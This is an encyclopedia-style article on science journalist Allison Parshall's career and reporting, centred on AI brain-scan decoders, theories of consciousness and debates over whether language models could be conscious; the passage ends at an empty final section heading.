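# Allison Parshall: career and reporting on mind, brain and artificial intelligence

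## Education, career and subjects covered

Allison Parshall is a science journalist and associate editor for mind and brain at the US magazine Scientific American. They report on psychiatry, neurology, language and consciousness, write the magazine's weekly online Science Quizzes and contribute to its podcast, *Science Quickly*. Artificial intelligence is a small part of this work, and Parshall mostly covers it in relation to the mind. They have reported on programs that use brain scans to reconstruct what a person sees or hears, whether a machine could be conscious, and what happens to people who take their problems to a chatbot.

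Two technologies appear repeatedly in those stories. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next; chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood flow in the brain, a slow and indirect sign of neural activity.

### Training and first articles

Parshall has a bachelor's degree in psychology from Georgetown University and a master's in science, health and environmental reporting from New York University. In Scientific American's early 2026 podcast episode *Consciousness explained*, they said, "I studied cognitive science in college." Scienceline's *Allison Parshall*, a biography from their time in graduate school, mentions both the psychology degree and "a background in cognitive science." The two are compatible, since cognitive science draws on psychology, neuroscience,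 linguistics, philosophy and computer science to study the mind. None of the biographies mentions a separate degree in cognitive science, so it may have been a minor or just some courses.

Parshall told the podcast's host, Kendra Pierre-Louis, that they were drawn to the philosophical side of the field. Parshall also remembered holding a human brain in college and being shaken by the thought that it had been a person.

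Parshall was in the fortieth class of New York University's Science, Health and Environmental Reporting Program, whose students run the online magazine Scienceline without pay. Scienceline published seven of Parshall's pieces between November 2021 and July 2022. The first was about phages, viruses that infect bacteria and that researchers hope to use against drug-resistant infections. Later ones covered a successor to the James Webb Space Telescope, overtone singing, cultured meat, and a South Bronx campaign for access to the waterfront. A June 2022 story, the closest to what Parshall covers now, drew on decades of psychology experiments showing how readily the brain accepts a virtual body as its own. At Scientific American, they returned to antibiotic resistance with stories on contaminated eyedrops and, in 2024, on a stage musical about penicillin.

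By the time the student biography appeared, Parshall had already written for Scientific American, Inverse and Quanta Magazine, which covers mathematics and basic science. The biographies list Inverse but give no titles of articles published there. For Quanta, Parshall wrote about quantum physics, a field far removed from psychology. *New Entanglement Results Hint at Better Quantum Codes* (2022) reports an experiment in Hefei, China, on entangled photons, particles of light that physicists must describe as a single system even when they are far apart.

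Ordinary explanations are hard to rule out in such an experiment. Two particles side by side might influence each other through stray radiation, so researchers separate them widely and measure them at almost the same instant, which leaves no time for such an influence to cross the gap. They then check the results against Bell inequalities, which limit how closely the measurements could agree if the particles were not linked in this way. Results that break the limit show what physicists call nonlocality. Physicists had done this with pairs before the Hefei team did it with three photons hundreds of meters apart, using a strict definition under which the three measuring devices could not communicate. A Canadian team had managed a three-way test at a distance in 2014, under a looser definition. This matters for cryptography because people who share entangled particles can use them as a secret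 key and run the same Bell test to confirm that the key is secure, even if someone has tampered with their equipment.

Parshall quotes five physicists in the piece, four of them from institutions outside China. Parshall directly states the main weakness, that something other than entanglement could still have produced the results, then quotes Xuemei Gu, one of the experiment's lead authors, who confirms that "We still have some open loopholes." The opening is less precise. Parshall writes there that a distant event can instantaneously affect the system in front of you, which could leave a newcomer thinking that entanglement carries messages. The measurements agree, but nobody can use that agreement to send a signal.

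### From general news to mind and brain

The oldest entry in Parshall's archive at Scientific American is a story about bacteria that become drug-resistant after contact with lead and other heavy metals. It appears a few entries before a piece on whether the fungus in the television series *The Last of Us* could really infect people. The series began in January 2023, so the bacteria story probably dates from around the start of that year. It may not be Parshall's first piece for the magazine, given the earlier mention in the student biography, and no biography gives the date they joined the staff.

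Parshall's early work was general science news. In the first months of 2023 they wrote about lasers that steer lightning, a pair of merging supermassive black holes, a home test that tells flu from COVID, and a trial in low- and middle-income countries in which a single antibiotic dose prevented one in three cases of maternal sepsis. They also compiled a regular page of short items from around the world for the April to July/August issues.

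Parshall also started working on podcasts early. An episode of *Science Quickly* about Cleo, an anonymous user who astonished an online mathematics forum in 2013 by posting answers without proofs, was one of the show's 2023 picks of the year. In 2024 Parshall often covered a subject in both print and audio, including the oxygen that mineral deposits on the deep seafloor appear to produce and the return of Przewalski's horses to Kazakhstan.

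An undated Live Science biography, *Allison Parshall*, describes an intermediate stage of the job, when Parshall was an associate news editor covering "biology, health, technology and physics". They also edited the quizzes and the Contributors column, in which the people behind each issue of Scientific American talk about their work. Their name is on the column from at least the July/August 2024 issue to the June 2025 issue. The column is not among their 2026 pieces, and their current biography doesn't mention it.

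The date Parshall became associate editor for mind and brain is less certain. Scientific American prints Parshall's current biography on old stories as well as new ones, so the title on a 2023 article may not be the one Parshall held that year. Pierre-Louis introduced Parshall as an associate editor in the 2026 episode, which followed a feature on consciousness in that year's February issue, so the new title dates from early 2026 at the latest. Parshall's subjects had begun to shift by the first half of 2025, with stories on autism, dementia research, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and a contest between two theories of consciousness.

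### The early AI stories

Parshall covered AI almost from the start, at first more in connection with art than with the mind. In early 2023 Parshall made a three-part podcast series on music. The first episode, *Artificial Intelligence Helped Make the Coolest Song You've Heard This Week*, looked at machine learning (software that picks up patterns from examples) as a musician's tool, using the example of a program that makes Western instruments sound like Thai ones. The second covered a new Google model that generates music from a typed description. In the third, Parshall asked what would happen to musicians if software could do the whole job, and the answer was that it could upend the industry.

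The order of the episodes makes sense because the worry in the third depends on the step from the first to the second. A program that changes the sound of an instrument still needs somebody to write and play the part, but one that works from a sentence of text may not. Listeners could judge by ear what the technology was able to do in 2023, but its effect on musicians' livelihoods was still a forecast.

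In 2023 Scientific American published Parshall's account of how Boris Eldagsen won a major photography contest with an AI-generated picture. Eldagsen described entering it as the act of a "cheeky monkey", and his win started an argument about whether such images belong in photography. *How This Real Image Won an AI Photo Competition*, published in Scientific American in 2024, covers the reverse case, in which a real photograph of a flamingo with its head tucked out of sight won a contest for AI images. The photographer took the result as proof that nature still outdoes machines.

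That is a big conclusion for the photographer to draw from a single prize. Each case involved one entry and one jury, so the two wins can't establish how often people mistake generated pictures for photographs, or the reverse. But they show that contest categories had come to depend on entrants being honest about how they made their pictures.

In a 2024 environmental story, Parshall examined how much energy Google would need to show AI-written answers to a billion people, as it was about to do that year. Parshall reported that generative AI, which produces new text or images, needs much more energy than a traditional keyword search. A keyword search looks terms up in an index built in advance, while an LLM computes each new answer piece by piece, running a very large network for each piece. The comparison dates from 2024, and the energy an answer takes depends on the model, the chips and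 the length of the reply, all of which have changed since.

In 2023, Parshall wrote two stories on using AI to interpret fMRI scans. Parshall began covering people's ideas about AI in 2025, with a story on the metaphors students use for ChatGPT. Judging by the headline, one of those metaphors was a drug.

### What the beat covers now

Parshall's author page in September 2026 listed their 24 latest pieces. The table below groups them by main subject, though some could go in more than one row.

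| Subject | Pieces | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatry and mental health | 4 | Possible changes to the system of psychiatric diagnosis |
| Screens, social media and misinformation | 4 | The backlash against screens in schools |
| Autism research and federal policy | 3 | A rival to the government's autism committee |
| Neurology | 3 | A shared genetic cause of two brain diseases |
| Language and communication | 3 | Vowel-like sounds in sperm whale clicks |
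| AI chatbots | 2 | Flattering advice and its effect on relationships |
| Consciousness | 1 | Psilocybin and the feeling of "oneness" |
| Other | 4 | How figure skaters land harder and harder jumps |

About three of the 24 stories deal directly with AI. Two are entirely about chatbots, as advisers and as a kind of second therapist. The third, about screens, deals partly with AI, covering school districts that are banning it and states that are limiting educational technology in classrooms.

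The autism pieces are the most political. Robert F. Kennedy, Jr., the US health secretary, overhauled the committee that guides federal spending on autism research. Autism scientists then formed their own group and announced a meeting for the same day as the new committee's first public session, which the committee later canceled. Parshall covered the cancellation and, separately, the rival group's meeting in Washington. She attributes to the scientists the charge that the federal committee includes vaccine skeptics and lacks scientific expertise.

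Much of Parshall's health reporting examines how much can be concluded from a result. One 2026 story concerns 988, the US crisis hotline. Suicide deaths among young adults fell after it launched, and they fell most in the states where use of the line had grown most. This would be expected if the hotline saves lives, but states differ in many other ways, and Parshall warns in the story's summary that the line alone may not explain the drop. Their piece on medical cannabis reports that two new reviews found little evidence that it works for anxiety, depression or post-traumatic stress disorder, the conditions for which people often take it. The findings in neurology are sometimes firmer. Two geneticists won a share of a 2026 Breakthrough Prize for discovering that amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which destroys the nerve cells that control movement, and frontotemporal dementia can have the same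 genetic cause.

AI has not taken up a larger share of Parshall's work as the technology has grown. Six of the 34 entries in the 2023 archive are about AI: the three music episodes, the Eldagsen story and the two stories on brain scans. AI is the subject of two pieces in a run of 24 from the middle months of 2024, the flamingo and energy stories, and of one among 24 from the first half of 2025, on the students' metaphors. These numbers are small and cover only parts of 2024 and 2025, so the dip may mean little. Still, there is no sign that Parshall is moving to AI full time.

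The count also gives a quiz-length item the same weight as a magazine feature. It leaves out the February 2026 feature on consciousness, which is too old to be among the 24 latest pieces, although AI provided much of the motivation for it. Parshall told Pierre-Louis that the question of AI "drove a lot of my interest" in finding out where consciousness research now stands.

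## Reporting on AI that decodes brain scans

Both of Parshall's 2023 stories about fMRI concern brain decoders, programs that infer from brain recordings what a person is seeing, hearing or imagining. One decoder produced pictures and the other text. Each combined the scans with a generative AI model that had already learned what pictures or sentences usually look like, so it could turn a weak signal into a coherent picture or sentence. That makes it hard to tell how much of the output came from the person in the scanner.

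### Pictures from brain scans

In *Scientific American*'s "AI Can Re-create What You See from a Brain Scan", Parshall described the work of Yu Takagi and Shinji Nishimoto, two researchers in Japan. They used existing brain scans from four of the eight people who had looked at 10,000 images over a year. They generated images with Stable Diffusion, which learns by adding noise to pictures and can then build new pictures out of noise.

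Parshall uses the example of an airplane to explain how the researchers connected brain scans to the image generator Stable Diffusion. A scan carries information about appearance (an angular, elongated object against a blue background) and meaning (an airplane in the sky). The brain processes these in different regions, and the researchers used simple linear models to match each to the part of Stable Diffusion that handles it.

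Parshall describes the study's limits at length. Each model worked for one person, who had to undergo a huge amount of scanning, and nobody knew whether the models would work for imagined pictures. Parshall interviewed four researchers who had no part in the study. One of them, Shailee Jain of the University of Texas at Austin, rejected a description circulating online, saying, "I don't think we're mind reading." Parshall mentions that Jain was also building decoders. Soon afterward, Jain co-authored the paper on the text decoder in Parshall's second story.

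Parshall writes that many of the image pairs the researchers "showcase" look strikingly similar, but doesn't explain how they chose the pictures. Takagi and Nishimoto generated five pictures for each scan and showed the one that scored closest to the original, as they disclosed in their paper. In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) shuffled the scan data until it held no information about what the person had seen, and picking the best of five still gave convincing pictures. They also tried the method on a second dataset, whose test images didn't overlap with the training images. The results looked realistic but were much less accurate, and the method turned even plain geometric shapes into realistic but incorrect images.

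Shirakawa and colleagues concluded that the decoder was mostly sorting scans into familiar categories while the generator filled in the rest. Some of them had a stake in the result because they had helped develop the method that did best in their comparison, a 2019 Kyoto project that Parshall mentions as a forerunner. That stake doesn't affect the shuffling test. Parshall was writing in 2023, before the 2024 test, but a sentence about the best-of-five selection would have helped readers judge the pictures.

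### How the text decoder works

Parshall's second story, *A Brain Scanner Combined with an AI Language Model* in *Scientific American*, is about a decoder that Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin described in *Nature Neuroscience* in May 2023.

The researchers' biggest obstacle was that fMRI is slow. After a burst of neural activity, the blood-oxygen signal takes about ten seconds to rise and fall, so more than 20 words can affect a single brain image, as Freeman explained in *Decoder generates language from non-invasive brain scans* (2023). Parshall gives the figure as up to about 20 words and compares the image to a long-exposure photograph of a busy sidewalk, in which movement blurs every face. Nobody can read individual words from such an image, and many different sentences would produce much the same pattern.

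Tang's team got around this by predicting in reverse, from words to brain activity. Three people each spent 16 hours in the scanner, over 15 sessions, listening to stories from programs such as *The Moth Radio Hour*. A language model turned the words of those stories into lists of numbers that represent their meaning in context. For each person, the researchers fitted a statistical model that relates those numbers to activity in each small patch of the brain. This second model can predict the scan that a new sentence should produce in that person's brain.

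The program then decodes a new scan by guessing and checking. GPT-1, an LLM from 2018, takes the text decoded so far and predicts likely next words. The brain model predicts the activity each candidate would cause, and the program keeps the candidates whose predictions best match the real scan. GPT-1 extends those, and the cycle repeats until the story ends. Without GPT-1, the program would have to try every English word at every step, and many nonsensical phrases would match the blurry scan about as well as a real sentence.

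Rainer Goebel of Maastricht University, whose lab uses fMRI for brain-computer interfaces, told the Science Media Centre, which gathers expert comment for journalists, that the language model can "mask" the scanner's poor timing, much as a word processor fixes misspelled words. But a program that favors likely sentences will produce one even where the scan provides little information.

### What the decoder recovered

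In Parshall's main example, a participant listened to a story whose narrator gets up from an air mattress and presses their face "against the glass" of a bedroom window, expecting to see a pair of eyes looking in but finding complete darkness. In the decoder's version, the narrator goes to "walk up to the window and open the glass", stands on tiptoe, peers out and sees nothing. This version keeps the window, the glass, the looking out and the empty view, but adds the tiptoes and omits the air mattress and the expected eyes, losing the reason the scene is frightening.

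The narrator is still "I" in that passage, but the decoder often gets pronouns wrong. In an example from UT Austin's *Brain Activity Decoder Can Reveal Stories in People's Minds* (2023), a participant heard "I don't have my driver's license yet" and the decoder produced a line about a "she" who had not even started learning to drive. Parshall adds that the decoder can't recover proper nouns such as names and places.

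The decoder's accuracy depends on the measure, and Parshall gives only the most favorable figure. Parshall reports that the decoder captured meaning better than chance at 72 to 82 percent of the time points in the stories. A line can beat chance and still be a poor paraphrase, so this doesn't mean the decoder was right about three quarters of the time. UT Austin reported that the output closely matched the original meaning about half the time. Science News' *Neuroscientists decoded people’s thoughts using brain scans* gives a word-for-word error rate of 92 to 94 percent, though that measure penalizes a good paraphrase almost as much as nonsense.

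The decoder also worked, less accurately, on one-minute stories that participants only imagined telling. The US National Institutes of Health, which helped fund the work, reported in its summary, *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023), that the researchers could tell from the output which of five stories a person had in mind. The decoder also performed better than chance when participants watched silent animated films, although the team had trained it only on speech. Huth told Parshall that this was more surprising than the imagined speech result, and suggested that the team was decoding "something that is deeper than language."

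Goebel was less impressed and called this part of the study exploratory, with little data and many more errors. That caution seems right for anyone hoping to use the decoder to communicate, because picking one story out of five is much easier than transcribing a thought.

Participants could also defeat the decoder. Huth said the output was gibberish when they silently told themselves a different story while listening. NIH reported that naming and imagining animals worked too.

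### How Parshall reported it

Parshall's explanation of the method agrees with other accounts of the paper. According to those accounts, each user needs hours of training, the scanner fills a room and costs millions of dollars, and everyday use is many years away.

The outside comment in Parshall's story is more favorable. Anna Ivanova of the Georgia Institute of Technology said there was a long way to go but that the results beat all earlier fMRI language decoding. Martin Schrimpf of EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, said they "just look really good." Goebel, by contrast, complained of "hand waving" about medical uses, arguing that a patient who can't speak needs above all a device that doesn't produce false statements and that this one made quite a lot of errors. Parshall mentions stroke patients near the top of the story but quotes nobody raising this objection.

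Parshall is careful with the term "mind reading". They open the text story by stating that fMRI "isn't a mind-reading tool", and in the image story they report that experts think the label overstates what the technology can do. Scientific American reprinted an updated version of the text story in a 2025 special edition under the title "AI Mind Reader", although magazine editors usually choose the titles.

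Parshall ends both stories on privacy, with Jain and Tang each arguing that people should address the risks before the technology is good enough to cause harm. But neither story includes the study's most direct privacy test, in which the researchers tried decoders on people whose scans were not used in training. Those decoders "performed barely above chance," according to the paper, as quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *Researchers Use A.I. to Decode Words From Brain Scans*. Smithsonian also reported the researchers' warning that even an inaccurate decoder's output could be "misinterpreted for malicious purposes," which is a real danger because the program's mistakes come out as readable sentences.

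The updated version mentions GPT-4o, a later model, but does not cover scientific developments after 2023. It still states that every user needs hours of scanning, although in 2024 Tang and Huth had presented a way to avoid much of it.

### Moving a decoder to another person

The omission bears on a disagreement in the story. Schrimpf guessed that decoders would need less tailoring to each person as researchers worked out what brains have in common. Huth thought that more accurate models would be more detailed and need even more tailoring.

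*Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities* (Tang and Huth, 2024) describes a "converter" for brain scans. Two reference participants each listened to ten hours of stories, enough to train decoders for them. A third person then heard or watched 70 minutes of stories or silent films that the other two had also heard or seen. The converter used these shared recordings to learn to predict, from the new person's brain activity, how the reference participants' brains would have responded. The researchers could then run the new person's scans through the converter and into the existing decoders.

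The converted decoders scored 9.2 standard deviations above chance after alignment with stories and 8.3 after alignment with films. A decoder trained on ten hours of the person's own data scored 15.3. But when the researchers gave both kinds the same small amount of data from the new person, the converted decoder scored higher. Live Science's *AI 'brain decoder' can read a person's thoughts* includes an example from the full 2025 study, in which the decoder turned a speaker's complaint about being a waitress in an ice cream parlor into "I was at a job I thought was boring."

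*Rapid cortical mapping with cross-participant encoding models* (Tang and Huth, 2026) shows the same pattern in mapping the concepts each part of the brain responds to. With 24 minutes of scans from a new person and hours of scans from other people, the researchers captured most of the detail in a map made from five hours of that person's own scans. The other people's scans helped less as the new person's data grew, but they still helped when there were more than three hours of it. The study had only four participants.

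Other groups' results are mixed. *Many Brains, One Geometry* (Khajehnejad, Tronti and colleagues, 2026) describes a single image decoder trained on eight fMRI datasets from 77 people. For eight participants with matched results, it ranked the correct image in its top ten 35 percent of the time, against 27 and 21 percent for two decoders of the usual kind, which are trained on one person. That supports Schrimpf, but when the decoder had to pick from the images of seven datasets at once, its top-ten accuracy ranged from 38 percent on one dataset to 0.3 percent on another.

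Speech decoding still seems to depend heavily on how much training data each person provides. *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025) reports top-ten accuracy of 27 percent for three people with 13.5 hours of training data each, and 6 percent for those with about four hours.

The results are even worse for electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through the scalp. Parshall reports that Huth's team hoped to adapt its findings to wearable methods, including EEG. In *Cross-subject decoding of imagined speech from scalp EEG* (2026), decoders trained on one person's imagined speech did better than chance on that person but performed at chance on everyone else in all three datasets. So far, Schrimpf's forecast has been more accurate about getting a usable fMRI decoder quickly, and Huth's about getting the most accurate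 one.

In *Mapping and decoding semantic representations in aphasia after stroke*, Tang, Millanski and colleagues (2025) also transferred decoders from healthy people to the kind of patient Parshall had in mind in her story. The decoders recovered the gist of films and stories that two people with aphasia, a language disorder, were watching or listening to. This doesn't show that a decoder can find the words a patient is struggling to say.

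### Mind captioning and mental privacy

Horikawa (2025), in *Mind captioning*, used a different method to turn brain activity into text. Six people each spent about 17 hours on the main experiments, watching more than 2,000 short silent videos and later recalling some of them. For each person, Horikawa trained a linear model to translate brain activity into a numerical summary of what a video's caption means. A language model then started with no description and revised its text over 100 rounds, keeping the versions whose meaning came closest to the summary decoded from the brain.

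*AI Decodes Visual Brain Activity*, a Scientific American story by Max Kozlov that first ran in *Nature*, gives the example of a video of someone jumping from the top of a waterfall. The text began as "spring flow" and ended as "a person jumps over a deep water fall on a mountain ridge."

The descriptions matched the correct video out of 100 about half the time, and nearly 40 percent of the time when the best participants recalled videos. Accuracy hardly fell when Horikawa excluded the brain's language areas, which suggests that the decoder relied on people's understanding of a scene rather than on words they were saying to themselves.

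Horikawa discusses reasons for caution. Participants read a description of each video before recalling it, which may have affected the scans. The videos also came from the web, so it's unclear whether the method could handle an unusual scene such as "a man bites a dog". Like the decoders in Parshall's story, these were specific to each participant, and they used slightly more scanning per person.

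The reasons to worry about mental privacy have grown stronger since 2023, when decoding someone's thoughts required them to cooperate for many hours in a scanner. Airhart reported in *Improved Brain Decoder Holds Promise for Communication in People With Aphasia* (2025) that the training time had fallen to about an hour, which a new user could spend watching Pixar shorts. People still had to cooperate, and could ruin the output by thinking about something else.

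Tang and Huth see a problem with consent, because people can no longer tell from the kind of data researchers collect what can be decoded from it. Someone who agrees to watch silent films may not realize that the recordings can help turn their thoughts into text. Horikawa worries that a decoder could reveal people's thoughts before they have decided whether to put them into words. Huth and Horikawa defended their decoders to Kozlov, saying that they require consent and can't make out private thoughts. "Nobody has shown you can do that, yet," Huth said.

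## Reporting on consciousness and whether AI could have it

Parshall's feature *Why consciousness is the hardest problem in science* covers the search for an explanation of consciousness, which means having subjective experience, as distinct from being intelligent or able to reflect on oneself. Researchers can use a brain decoder to work out that someone is watching a person jump from a waterfall, but the decoded text doesn't explain why watching it feels like anything. Scientific American ran the feature in its February 2026 print issue as "The Hardest Problem". The feature followed Parshall's 2025 news story about a contest between two theories and led to the podcast interview with Pierre-Louis.

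Parshall argues in the feature that neuroscientists have learned a lot about consciousness without agreeing on what it is. AI gets only a few paragraphs, mostly near the end, but Parshall presents it as a major reason the question has become urgent.

### What researchers have learned

Neuroscientists mostly avoided consciousness until 1990, when Christof Koch and Francis Crick published a plan for studying it. One approach uses pictures that people can see in two ways, such as a drawing that looks like either a vase or two faces. Because the picture stays the same, brain activity that changes with what the person sees may be related to consciousness. Early studies of this kind suggested that awareness doesn't arise where signals from the eyes first reach the brain's outer layer. The cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons, also seems not to be involved.

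In 1998 Koch bet the philosopher David Chalmers a case of wine that researchers would find a clear pattern of brain activity underlying consciousness within 25 years. Koch lost the bet and gave Chalmers the wine in June 2023.

The most practical result in the feature comes from Marcello Massimini, a neurophysiologist at the University of Milan. His team sends a painless magnetic pulse into the brain and records the response with electrodes on the scalp. In people who are awake or dreaming, the pulse sets off a complex pattern that spreads widely, while in dreamless sleep the response fades quickly. The researchers reduce the response to a single number, the perturbational complexity index. When they tested patients with brain injuries, those with more complex responses were more likely to be conscious.

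Parshall calls the index crude but quite reliable. It estimates how conscious someone is, not what they are experiencing, so it can't explain why a toothache feels different from a headache. Any such measure also ultimately depends on people's own reports. Parshall's example is slow-wave sleep, which scientists usually treat as unconscious even though people sometimes report dreams when they wake from it. Reports from an LLM are even harder to use, because it learned to write from text by people who describe their experiences all the time.

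### Two theories and a joint test

According to global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), information becomes conscious when it is broadcast across the brain. Parshall compares the workspace to a stage. The buzz of a refrigerator can go unnoticed until a surge of activity, which researchers call ignition, puts it in the spotlight. The rest of the brain can then use it to direct attention or guide action. Supporters of GNWT think the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is especially important for this.

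Integrated information theory (IIT) starts from experience and works back to the kind of physical system that could have it. Any experience is rich in information because it is one of a vast number of possible experiences. It is also unified. On Scientific American's podcast, Parshall gives the example of having a toothache while worrying about your mother. You can tell the two apart, but you experience them as one whole. According to IIT, consciousness therefore depends on how richly and inseparably a physical system integrates information. A camera sensor takes in a lot of information, but each of its light detectors works alone, so it integrates almost none. Supporters of IIT think the integration in human brains happens mainly toward the back.

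The earlier Scientific American news story, *Where does consciousness come from?*, gives a looser version, in which more information roughly means the possibility of more consciousness. That would make the camera sensor a good candidate for consciousness. The feature and the podcast both include the requirement that the information be integrated.

The news story is about the Cogitate Consortium, which brought supporters of both theories together with neutral researchers. They agreed in advance on what each theory predicted and which results would count as failures, and the neutral teams ran the experiment. The results appeared in *Nature* as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025). Koch and Chalmers are both co-authors, but Parshall mentions only Koch's role, and only in the news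 story.

The study had 256 participants. The researchers scanned 120 with fMRI and 102 with magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. Everyone viewed a series of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each and looked out for particular targets. The main results come from fewer people, because the team excluded some participants and used a third of the remaining fMRI and magnetoencephalography data to tune its methods. That left 73 people for fMRI, 65 for magnetoencephalography and about 30 patients with electrodes.

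| What the team tested | GNWT prediction | Result | IIT prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the brain holds information about an image | The prefrontal cortex holds it | True of the category, such as face or object; not of identity, and barely of orientation | The back of the brain holds it, and the prefrontal cortex adds nothing | Confirmed |
| How activity changes over time | The prefrontal cortex responds when the image appears and again when it vanishes | Only the first response appeared | Activity at the back lasts as long as the image | Confirmed for category but not for orientation |
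| Which areas synchronize | The prefrontal cortex briefly synchronizes with areas that respond to faces or objects | Failed on the agreed measure; an exploratory measure found a brief link | Areas at the back stay synchronized with one another | Failed; the links were brief |

Parshall correctly reports each theory's most serious failure: the missing second response for GNWT and the missing sustained synchrony for IIT. The missing response is hard to attribute to weak equipment, because the team detected a strong response in the prefrontal cortex when the same images appeared and responses in visual areas when the images disappeared. The evidence against IIT is less secure because the patients had few electrodes in the early visual areas, 12 in one analysis compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

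Parshall leaves out GNWT's other big problem: the team found little information in the prefrontal cortex about which face a person was seeing or which way it was turned. People were aware of these details, so the prefrontal cortex should have contained them if it broadcasts everything in consciousness. The feature also says the predictions compare images that people consciously perceive with images they don't. Studies in this field usually make that comparison, but Ferrante and colleagues made every image easy to see so that a failed prediction couldn't be blamed on a faint signal.

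The experiment tested where and when activity appears in the brain because the theories' central claims, about broadcasting and integrated information, are much harder to test directly. A supporter of GNWT could therefore drop its claim about the prefrontal cortex and still defend the idea of a workspace. Parshall doesn't mention that, for the same reason, the results reveal little about AI. An LLM has no prefrontal cortex, and the experiment doesn't show whether broadcasting information would be enough to make any system conscious.

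Koch and Giulio Tononi, who developed IIT, are now taking part in an animal version, which will test IIT and global neuronal workspace theory in mice and nonhuman primates. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

### The pseudoscience letter

In September 2023, three months after the consortium presented its first results, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience. The New York Times (2025) reported that Hakwan Lau, a neuroscientist with his own theory of consciousness, helped write the letter after reviewing the Cogitate paper for *Nature* and concluding that it didn't meaningfully test the theories.

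Parshall writes in the feature that the letter focused less on the theory than on what its writers saw as credulous media coverage. But they also had a substantial complaint about IIT, which was that it implies consciousness could exist in unexpected places, perhaps even in plants, and nobody knows how to check. Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity* reproduces a passage in which the signatories argued that the "pseudoscience" label should apply until the theory "as a whole" is testable, not just parts of it that many other theories share.

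Parshall's 2025 story explains this objection better, as a complaint that nobody could disprove IIT's core claims with current technology. The critics later argued in *What Makes a Theory of Consciousness Unscientific?* (IIT-Concerned, Klincewicz and Cheng, 2025) that those claims are untestable "even in principle". That is a much more serious charge, since many good theories couldn't be tested until better instruments existed.

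Tononi, Albantakis and other supporters replied in the same journal with *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?*. They insisted that IIT explains consciousness in "objective, testable terms" and described the attack as a symptom of a crisis in the dominant view that the mind is a kind of computation. Chalmers thinks IIT has many problems but still objected to the label. In a post that ScienceAlert reprinted, he compared it to "dropping a nuclear bomb over a regional dispute."

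The Cogitate results can't settle this. IIT made predictions that could fail, and one did, so parts of it are testable. But its critics questioned the core of the theory, which the experiment didn't test. Joel Snyder, one of the critics, told The New York Times that other theories could have produced the same predictions. Parshall quotes two consciousness researchers, Seth and Erik Hoel, against the letter but quotes none of its supporters by name, so the worry about the field's reputation comes across more clearly than the scientific objection.

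### The arguments about AI

In 2022 a Google engineer publicly claimed that the company's language model LaMDA appeared to be conscious. Google replied that there was no evidence of this and "lots of evidence against it." Chalmers told Parshall he found this odd, because nobody has shown that such systems are not conscious. "We don't have that kind of proof," he said. He is right that there is no proof, but Google had only claimed that the evidence was against it. The lack of proof is a reason to avoid certainty, but it doesn't make it likely that LaMDA felt anything, since nobody can prove that a thermostat isn't conscious either.

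Some researchers want to look inside LLMs for the kind of broadcasting GNWT describes. This assumes that the brain is a sort of biological computer, so that a machine doing the right processing could be conscious whatever it is made of. Parshall asks whether an LLM does something similar to broadcasting and leaves the question open. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) describes a 2023 review in which neuroscientists, philosophers and AI researchers compared AI systems with several theories and found no strong candidate for consciousness. It also cites a paper by the philosopher Simon Goldstein and a co-author arguing that if the workspace theory is right, language agents (programs that use an LLM to plan and act) may already be conscious.

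A system can have something like a workspace in its design without relying on it. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) sets out a test for this, using models with a built-in workspace. The test cuts off the broadcast to every part of the model for each word the model generates. If the model performs just as well without the broadcast, it wasn't relying much on the workspace. *The Ignition Index* (2026) concerns another measure, intended to detect workspace activity in language models. A positive result on either would be evidence of consciousness only to the extent that GNWT is true.

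Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, doubts the starting assumption. Brains have electric fields and chemical signals and consist of living cells that consume energy, he told Parshall, and "It's a massive assumption that none of these things matter." This shows that the computer comparison leaves a lot out, but not that consciousness depends on any of it. Seth thinks consciousness is closely tied to life, but he allows that something might be conscious without being alive, just as aircraft fly without flapping their wings.

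Massimini and Koch, who favor IIT, reject the idea that a simulation could be conscious. As Massimini put it, "simulating a storm will not get you wet." But some simulations do produce the real thing. A computer that simulates a person doing arithmetic gets real answers. The two sides disagree about whether consciousness is more like wetness or more like arithmetic, so the storm comparison doesn't help to decide between them.

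Parshall describes the IIT position as a belief that the physical "stuff" of a system matters, which makes it sound closer to Seth's than it is. In IIT, consciousness depends on how a system's physical parts affect one another. An ordinary chip running an LLM doesn't have the right structure, however brain-like the software, but the theory doesn't rule out consciousness in a machine with different hardware. Parshall explains this better in the podcast. Asked whether IIT means people could build a conscious network, they answer "Yes and no," then explain that current chips only simulate integrated nodes.

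### Parshall's own view

In their own voice, Parshall writes that LLMs can imitate consciousness well but are "most likely the zombies" that philosophers imagined. A philosophical zombie behaves as if conscious but has no experience. Philosophers often add that it is physically identical to a human, which no LLM is, so Parshall is using the term loosely. Parshall immediately qualifies the judgment by asking whether anyone can prove that LLMs aren't conscious before scientists agree on how consciousness works. Scientific American listed a companion article beside the feature under a blunter headline, "AI isn't conscious—but we may be bringing it to life".

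Parshall's "most likely" is reasonable, though the feature gives no source for it. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) reports that the Digital Consciousness Model, which combines evidence from many theories, started with a probability of about 17 percent that LLMs from 2024 were conscious and lowered it to about 8 percent. Such estimates depend heavily on their inputs. The paper's own model, applied to two hypothetical expert readings of current LLMs, gives 39.7 percent for one and 0.5 percent for the other.

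On the podcast, Parshall distinguished consciousness from ability, saying that a system may do things humans can't without having any first-person experience. AI had drawn Parshall to the subject, and they said it was "lighting a fire under everybody," giving LaMDA as an example. When the model claimed to be sentient, people asked consciousness researchers what they had learned that might apply to a machine. Parshall thinks the episode showed how little of their knowledge about brains researchers can apply to machines.

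### "Which word comes next"

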